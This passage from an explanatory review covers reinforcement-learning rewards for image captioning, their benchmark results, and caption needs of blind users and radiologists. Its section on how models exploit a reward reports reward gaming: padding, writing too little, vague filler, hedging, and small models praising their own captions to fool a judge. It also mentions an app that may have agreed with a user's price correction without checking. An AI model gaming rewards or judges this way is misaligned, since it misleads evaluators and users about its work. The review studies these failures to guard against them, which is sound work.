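$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i} - \bar{R}_k}{s_k}$$

This keeps a reward that varies widely within a group from drowning out the others.

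They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on roughly 90,000 images with new reference captions from GPT-5-mini. The table compares their 3B model with two others trained from the same base model. DCScore combines the precision and recall of individual claims. A negative CapArena score means a model's captions usually lose. The last column shows the average score on ten general vision benchmarks.

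| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 | 72.6 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 | 72.3 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 | 70.7 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 | 72.7 |

Each method does best on tests that resemble its reward. CapRL, trained on questions, gains most on CaptionQA, but its captions are three times as long as the base model's and lose more often in direct comparisons. RubiCap improves little on any caption test at this size, although the 7B version gained 4.5 points on DCScore and 9.0 on CapArena. BalCapRL has the most even gains, but its rewards closely resemble DCScore, which gives it an advantage on that measure.

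### How models exploit a reward

Reward gaming means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. Ye and colleagues provoked it by removing parts of their own method.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No reward for good writing | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No length limits | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
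| Upper length limit only | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| Vague claims count as correct | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

A second table in the same study gives a CapArena score of −19.0 for what appears to be the full method, so differences of a few points on that benchmark mean little, but the differences here are much larger.

Models trained with a coverage reward usually become verbose. Without the writing reward, captions became nearly twice as long and scored better on DCScore and CaptionQA, but lost far more comparisons. While developing their own reward, Hu and colleagues found that a model trained only for coverage repeated or reworded the details that earned the most reward.

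The opposite response is to describe too little. With no limits on length, captions shrank from the base model's 131 to 81, even though recall was still one of the rewards. An upper limit alone didn't help, because the model was already avoiding mistakes by writing less. Captions recovered only when the writing reward also required them to be at least half as long as the reference.

Vague text can persist under both kinds of reward, and a checker may even count it as true. When Ye and colleagues dropped the requirement that a claim refer to something a person could point to, the model described three stone blocks with remarks on harmony, tranquillity and the beauty of nature. Hedging is a related problem, since "possibly a microwave" is hard to mark as false. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows one hedge per 90 words and cuts the reward by about 10% for each additional one, which reduced hedges from 1.75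 to 0.89 per 100 words.

A model can also exploit the judge's errors. Huang and colleagues used a reward in which a VLM scored each caption against a reference from 0 to 10. Their smaller models learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. The judge gave these texts high scores, but with PixMo-Cap data, the 3B model won only 7.8% of comparisons with its base model. Lu and colleagues told their judge to penalise statements such as "all elements have been described".

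### Different rewards for different parts of a caption

Hu and colleagues designed PAGER for two problems they had found in long captions, contradictions in the middle and vague text at the end. As in their analysis of those problems, a text-only judge checks each new caption against the claims in a human reference. The reward has four terms:

- **Coverage:** each supported claim adds its weight and each contradicted claim subtracts half its weight, all divided by the total weight. Missing claims count as zero.
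- **Middle:** supported claims about visual details or relations earn a bonus of 0.3 times their share of the total weight if they appear in the second or third quarter.
- **Ending:** the reward falls by 0.2 times the share of vague sentences in the last quarter.
- **Length:** a caption has a budget of 512 characters plus 100 for each reference claim. With $x$ characters over budget, it loses $0.05\log(1+x)$.

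A reference with six claims gives a budget of 1,112 characters. A caption 100 characters over this budget loses 0.23, and one 1,000 characters over loses 0.35, so the penalty grows quickly at first and then slowly.

The base model was Qwen3-VL-4B. Filtering reduced 500,000 candidate images from PixMo to about 298,000. The table shows results on 198 other images. Its second column gives the rise in the share of contradicted sentences from the first quarter to the middle half, in percentage points. The remaining columns describe the last quarter.

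| Model | Rise in the middle | Supported | Contradicted | Vague or unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.6 | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Trained to imitate PixMo captions | 9.1 | 29.6% | 26.7% | 43.7% |
| CapRL | 12.5 | 39.5% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| PAGER | 3.6 | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |

PAGER reduced the share of contradicted sentences in the middle of descriptions from about 42% to 35%. The first quarter barely changed, so the improvement came in the part the reward targeted. Having separate reward terms for the middle and the ending mattered. Replacing them with a single reward that grew towards the end made the last quarter slightly less vague, but the model had replaced filler with false details, and 29.1% of the sentences there were contradicted.

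PAGER's DCScore rose from 0.507 to 0.526 on one set of images and from 0.482 to 0.502 on another, but CapRL scored higher on both, with 0.552 and 0.524. On the first set, PAGER's captions grew from 257 to 412 tokens, although CapRL's were even longer.

One example is a photograph of an arcade machine for the game *Cruis'n World*, which the base model named correctly. CapRL's caption called it "Crashin' World" and compounded the error by suggesting it was a version of *Crash Bandicoot*, a different game. PAGER's caption had the right title but ended with a claim that it contained no speculative details, which is close to the self-praise that other rewards penalise.

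A more serious gap in PAGER is that its judge never receives the image, so it penalizes an invented microwave only if the microwave contradicts the reference. The ending term doesn't penalize the microwave either, because the sentence is specific. The results are therefore better evidence that PAGER reduces wrong descriptions than that it reduces invented objects.

### Whether people see the same improvement

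Using the same judge for training and evaluation may exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a model's captions contain 100 errors, of which the judge detects 80. If training removes half of the detected errors and none of the others, the number of detected errors falls by 50%, from 80 to 40, while the true number falls by 40%, from 100 to 60. Training may also increase the number of errors that the judge misses, because captions with those errors get higher rewards than captions with errors it detects.

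In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the same Gemini model wrote the references, judged the training and counted the remaining errors. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%, which supports the labels but doesn't test whether people would find fewer errors after training. The correlation between Gemini's hallucination counts and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.65 before reinforcement learning to about 0.45 after it. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the remaining errors being subtler, but it would also occur if the trained model had learned to make errors that Gemini misses.

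PAGER keeps most of its gains under a different judge. According to DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not used in training, the middle rise and contradictions at the end both fell by 4.8 points, compared with 6.0 and 6.3 points according to the training judge. Five volunteers also ranked captions of 100 images without knowing which model had written them. PAGER received 77.8% of the first-place votes, CapRL 18.2% and the model trained to imitate PixMo captions 4.0%. The volunteers were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers. The original Qwen model was not among the choices, so the vote doesn't show how much PAGER improved on it. The vote also measures overall preference, which depends on style and completeness as well as accuracy.

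Lu and colleagues tested factual errors more directly. A judge model proposed errors and omissions in five models' captions of 500 images, and the company's own annotators confirmed or rejected them. VCap had 494 confirmed errors, compared with 442 for Seed 2.0 Pro, 576 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 996 for GPT-5.4. It had the fewest confirmed omissions and the best average rank. These are good results for a model with 8 billion parameters, although the annotators never saw errors that the judge missed.

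The training reward matched the human ranking on only 61.1% of caption pairs, even with ties counted as matches. A reward this noisy can evidently still improve a model over many examples, but it is unreliable for judging which of two captions is better. VCap's captions also averaged 1,511 words, about three times as many as the next longest. The annotators counted errors and omissions, so their ranking doesn't show whether anyone would want to read descriptions that long.

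## Descriptions for blind users and draft radiology reports

A phone reading at 150 words a minute would take about ten minutes to read one of VCap's captions aloud. Many blind people listen to descriptions this way, so a longer description takes more of their time, and they usually can't compare the text with the picture. A radiologist who receives a machine-written draft report has the scan on screen and can check every claim, but the draft only saves time if the checking is quick.

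### Trust in wrong captions

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues noted in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017) that researchers often tested captions on sighted people who could see the image. MacLeod and colleagues instead studied how six blind or visually impaired people dealt with captions of social media images. The participants trusted the captions a great deal, and when a caption didn't fit its context, they filled in details that made the two fit together.

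Suppose a friend posts the kitchen photograph with the comment "Finally got rid of the microwave!" and the caption mentions a microwave. A reader could realize from the mismatch that the caption is wrong, but might instead conclude that the friend has posted an old photograph and go on believing the caption.

The captioners of that time wrote much simpler text than a VLM does, and people interviewed later were more cautious. Participants in *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) treated all information as tentative and looked for cues in sources they knew were unreliable. For *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people who used tools such as ChatGPT. Whether they checked an answer depended on the context, the stakes, how easily they could check it and how believable it was. Believability is a poor test for this kind of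 error, because the language prior produces objects that are likely in the scene, such as a microwave in a kitchen.

### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,070 US AI users with disabilities and 665 without. A follow-up report by Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), *Innovation for Access*, covers the 622 participants who used AI to describe pictures or read text from them, 290 of whom were blind or had low vision.

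| | Blind and low-vision users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Read text | 93% | 60% |
| Describe scenes | 78% | 44% |
| Describe photos | 78% | 42% |
| Use descriptions at least daily | 51% | 9% |
| Report a mistake that hurt them | 21% | about 9% |

One benefit is privacy, depending on how the tool handles images. If it neither saved nor shared them, 60% of all users would rather have it read sensitive papers than ask a person. Only 17% of disabled users would prefer the tool if it shared images with a technology company.

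One participant asked for the directions on a tube of topical medicine, and the AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". This error was easy to catch because topical medicine isn't chewed, but if the AI had changed "apply twice a day" to "apply four times a day", the user would have had no reason to doubt it. Another participant used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and a human check then found mistakes that would have led to a seriously wrong filing.

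Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users suffer more from errors because they can't check descriptions visually and because they use the tools for more serious matters. Blind users also use the tools far more often, which gives them more chances to encounter a harmful error, so the gap between 21% and 9% doesn't measure the effect of blindness alone. The figures also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

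Accuracy ratings give some indication of how many errors users miss. Among disabled users, 59% called visual descriptions "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of nondisabled users. For automatic subtitles of speech, the figures were 50% and 59%. The foundation's main report, quoted in *When Help Makes Things Up* (SmarterArticles, 2026), concludes that disabled people detect errors more easily in subtitles than in visual descriptions. That is plausible, since a deaf viewer can often compare subtitles with lips and gestures. But the comparison is rough because the disabled groups also included many people who could see the pictures or hear the speech.

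### Ten days with Be My AI

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Maryland, collected blind users' conversations with Be My AI instead of relying on what people remember, as surveys do. Be My AI is a feature of the Be My Eyes app that describes a photograph and then answers questions about it. Eleven blind participants tried five tasks in the laboratory, used the app in their daily lives for ten days and then discussed the results in interviews. The data cover 418 interactions, 363 of them from daily life.

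In a typical everyday interaction, the participant entered 10 words and the app returned 160. Much of this imbalance arises because the app doesn't let users send a question with the first photograph, so every conversation starts with a general description. More than half of the participants considered this a critical limitation. One of them was looking for her keys and had to listen to a description of the room first. A participant in another study, *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), had the same complaint: "I don't need to know there's a table there."

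According to a news report by Mirchandani (2026), *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, the Maryland study found that the app often gives lengthy answers instead of the specific information people need. However, participants reported that 286 of the 363 everyday interactions succeeded after a few turns at most, 53 were unsuccessful, and 24 were long conversations with mixed results. The app usually gave participants the information, but often only after a description they had not requested.

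Success here means that the participant was satisfied, whether or not the answer was correct. When the app gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, the participant knew the salad couldn't be that old. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which were hard to check. The share of correct answers may therefore be lower than the share of satisfied participants.

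A shorter default wouldn't suit everyone either. Participants wanted detail in an unfamiliar room, so that they could form a mental map of it, but only a "yes" or a "no" when they were at home and in a hurry. One participant, searching for her TV remote, would have preferred to be told simply that it wasn't in the photo, so that she could take the next one sooner.

Many blind users wanted an overview first and details on request. An overview would also make omissions easier to notice. When one participant used the app to read a large restaurant menu, it repeatedly left out sections, and she had to keep asking. If it had started by listing starters, main courses and desserts, she would have known which sections were missing.

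The app also gave positions relative to the photograph, such as "top left of the image", which can be accurate but of little use to someone who can't see the frame. Participants preferred directions relative to their own body, their hand or a familiar object. One got around this by telling the app that her next photo would show her hand touching a bottle, and asking which way to move it.

### Moving the camera

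In about 16% of the everyday interactions, the app couldn't answer from the first photograph. Taking more photographs solved about two thirds of these cases, but the app gave little help with taking them. It recommended good lighting and a steady hand when the problem was usually that the object was out of focus or partly outside the frame. One participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture, but still couldn't get a clear one.

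Google launched Guided Vision on 1 October 2026 as part of the Gemini Live assistant. The user shares the phone's camera and hears descriptions in real time. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that the model can ask the user to pan right, tilt down or step back if it needs a better view. Google developed the feature with Aira, a service that assists blind people, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers. One use, according to Google's description reposted on the forum AppleVis, is reading the fine print on a food label.

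A better picture can supply information that no improvement to the caption can. If the print on the cup in the kitchen faces the wall, a model can only guess the word, just as when compression removes it. Turning the cup or moving the camera can bring the print into view. Moving closer also helps when the print is visible but small. At half the distance, letters appear about twice as tall and twice as wide, so they cover roughly four times as many patches.

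The method works only if the model detects that the view is inadequate. A model that fills in a cropped label from its language prior won't prompt the user for another picture, and the tests with missing images showed how readily models fill in what isn't visible. Spoken cues also don't make the descriptions safe to walk by, and Keverenge warns against relying on Guided Vision for navigation or obstacle detection, or as a replacement for a white cane.

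### What users want to hear about uncertainty

In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) reports Anders Søgaard's finding that AI systems for blind users often answer without signalling uncertainty and can't reliably tell knowledge from guesswork. The article gives the example of a person holding two almost identical boxes of medicine.

Attaching a warning to every doubtful sentence would not work well yet, because present detectors are too weak. The detector in the earlier calculation would flag about every fourth sentence of a GPT-5 caption, and only about one in five of its warnings would be correct. Most listeners would probably soon ignore them.

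Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* preferred a conversation in which they could question the system's confidence and direct it to the object they meant. In the Maryland study, people wanted extra verification when the stakes were high, but sometimes they just wanted an estimate. One asked, "If you were to guess, how deep is the snow?" The app tended to avoid such estimates, even when the user had made clear that a guess would do. A rough figure, labelled as a guess, would have been more useful to him than a refusal.

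The SHEEP guidelines treat a hedged claim as if it were unhedged, and ClaimDiff-RL cuts the reward for frequent hedges. Both rules make sense if a model could otherwise avoid penalties by hedging, but in a tool for blind users they could also discourage useful warnings. A hedge is more useful if it gives the reason and the next step, for example "the last digit is blurred, so please move closer". VerifAI, a prototype by summer fellows at the University of Maryland, can ask for a clearer photo when its answer might otherwise be inaccurate, according to UMIACS, the university's computing institute.

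Without such help, people improvise ways to check the answers. One participant in the Maryland study asked about colours several times and trusted an answer that stayed the same. Others compared several apps. As with judge models, repeating a question doesn't reveal systematic errors, and different apps may share the same weaknesses. Challenging the answer is risky too. When an app read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, the participant asked whether it was really $69.99, and the app corrected itself. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had checked the image again or just agreed with him. For medicines, several participants asked a sighted person instead.

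### How a model drafts a radiology report

A radiology report usually lists findings, such as fluid around a lung, and ends with an impression, a short conclusion for the doctor who ordered the scan. A VLM trained on scans and their reports can draft this text the way it would generate a caption, often with the reason for the examination as extra input. A radiologist then edits and signs the draft.

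Overlap in wording is an especially bad measure here. If the reference is "There is no pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), the draft "There is a pneumothorax" matches three of its four words and means the opposite. Clinical scoring therefore compares findings. A program or a judge model extracts each finding from the draft and the radiologist's report, then counts false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong degrees of severity. A simple score is

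$$\frac{m}{m+e}$$

where $m$ is the number of matching findings and $e$ the number of clinically significant errors. A draft with four matching findings, one invented and one missed, scores 4/6, or 67%. It would get the same score whether the missed finding was a collapsed lung or a small fracture, so the types of error need separate counts as well.

The safety of signed reports depends on both the drafts and the radiologists' corrections, so a good score on drafts alone doesn't establish it. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of drafts miss an important finding and radiologists catch 80% of these omissions. Then 1% of signed reports would still miss an important finding. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often the same radiologists miss such findings without drafts. Any estimate of the time saved must also account for the time spent checking drafts. A fair test would compare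 reports on similar cases written with and without drafts, and record which errors the radiologists corrected. Multiple-choice benchmarks can't replace this test, since a model without access to the images beat radiologists on one for chest X-rays.

### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiologists normally have a patient's earlier scans, so their reports contain sentences such as "The heart is enlarged, unchanged from the previous examination." If developers train a model on these reports but give it only the current scan, the loss rewards it for writing comparisons that it cannot make from one scan. As with training captions that mention an unseen microwave, the model learns to write "unchanged" about as often as the reports do, whether or not the patient's condition has changed.

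This differs from inventing an object, because the heart may really be enlarged and a box around it would be correct. Nobody can confirm or refute "unchanged" from the current scan alone, because the claim compares it with an earlier one. The error can also be harmful, since "unchanged" implies that a finding is old and probably stable, while a new finding may call for urgent treatment.

This kind of hallucination is unusually easy to detect when no earlier scan was available. A program can check which images and reports the model received. If none came from an earlier examination, every comparison in the draft is unsupported, and the program can flag it without analysing the image. Developers can also remove comparisons from the training reports or give the model the earlier scan. Supplying the scan makes the comparison checkable but doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. A good test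 would be to replace the earlier scan with one that shows a normal heart. If the draft still contains "unchanged", the model is repeating a common phrase from its training reports instead of comparing the scans.

### The cost of leaving something out

A blind user can often fix an omission by asking another question. If the app doesn't mention the cups, the user can ask what is next to the stove. This fails when the user doesn't know there is anything to ask about, as with the missing menu sections, and the omission can be dangerous when the missing item is a hot drink beside the user's hand. An invented detail is usually harder to fix because the user has an answer and no reason to ask again.

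How confident a model should be before it states a detail depends on the request. If a wrong cushion colour does as much harm as a right one does good, the earlier rule for when to guess lets a model mention the colour when its confidence is above 50%. If a wrong dose of medicine does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be more than 99% confident or ask for another photograph. A single threshold for all descriptions would either leave out useful cushion colours or allow too many wrong doses.

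In radiology, an invented finding in a draft report can lead to needless scans and worry, but the radiologist at least knows where to check for it. If the draft lists a nodule in the upper left lung, looking at that area may be enough to reject it. To find a nodule that the draft missed, the radiologist has to search the whole scan, which is the work the draft was supposed to reduce.
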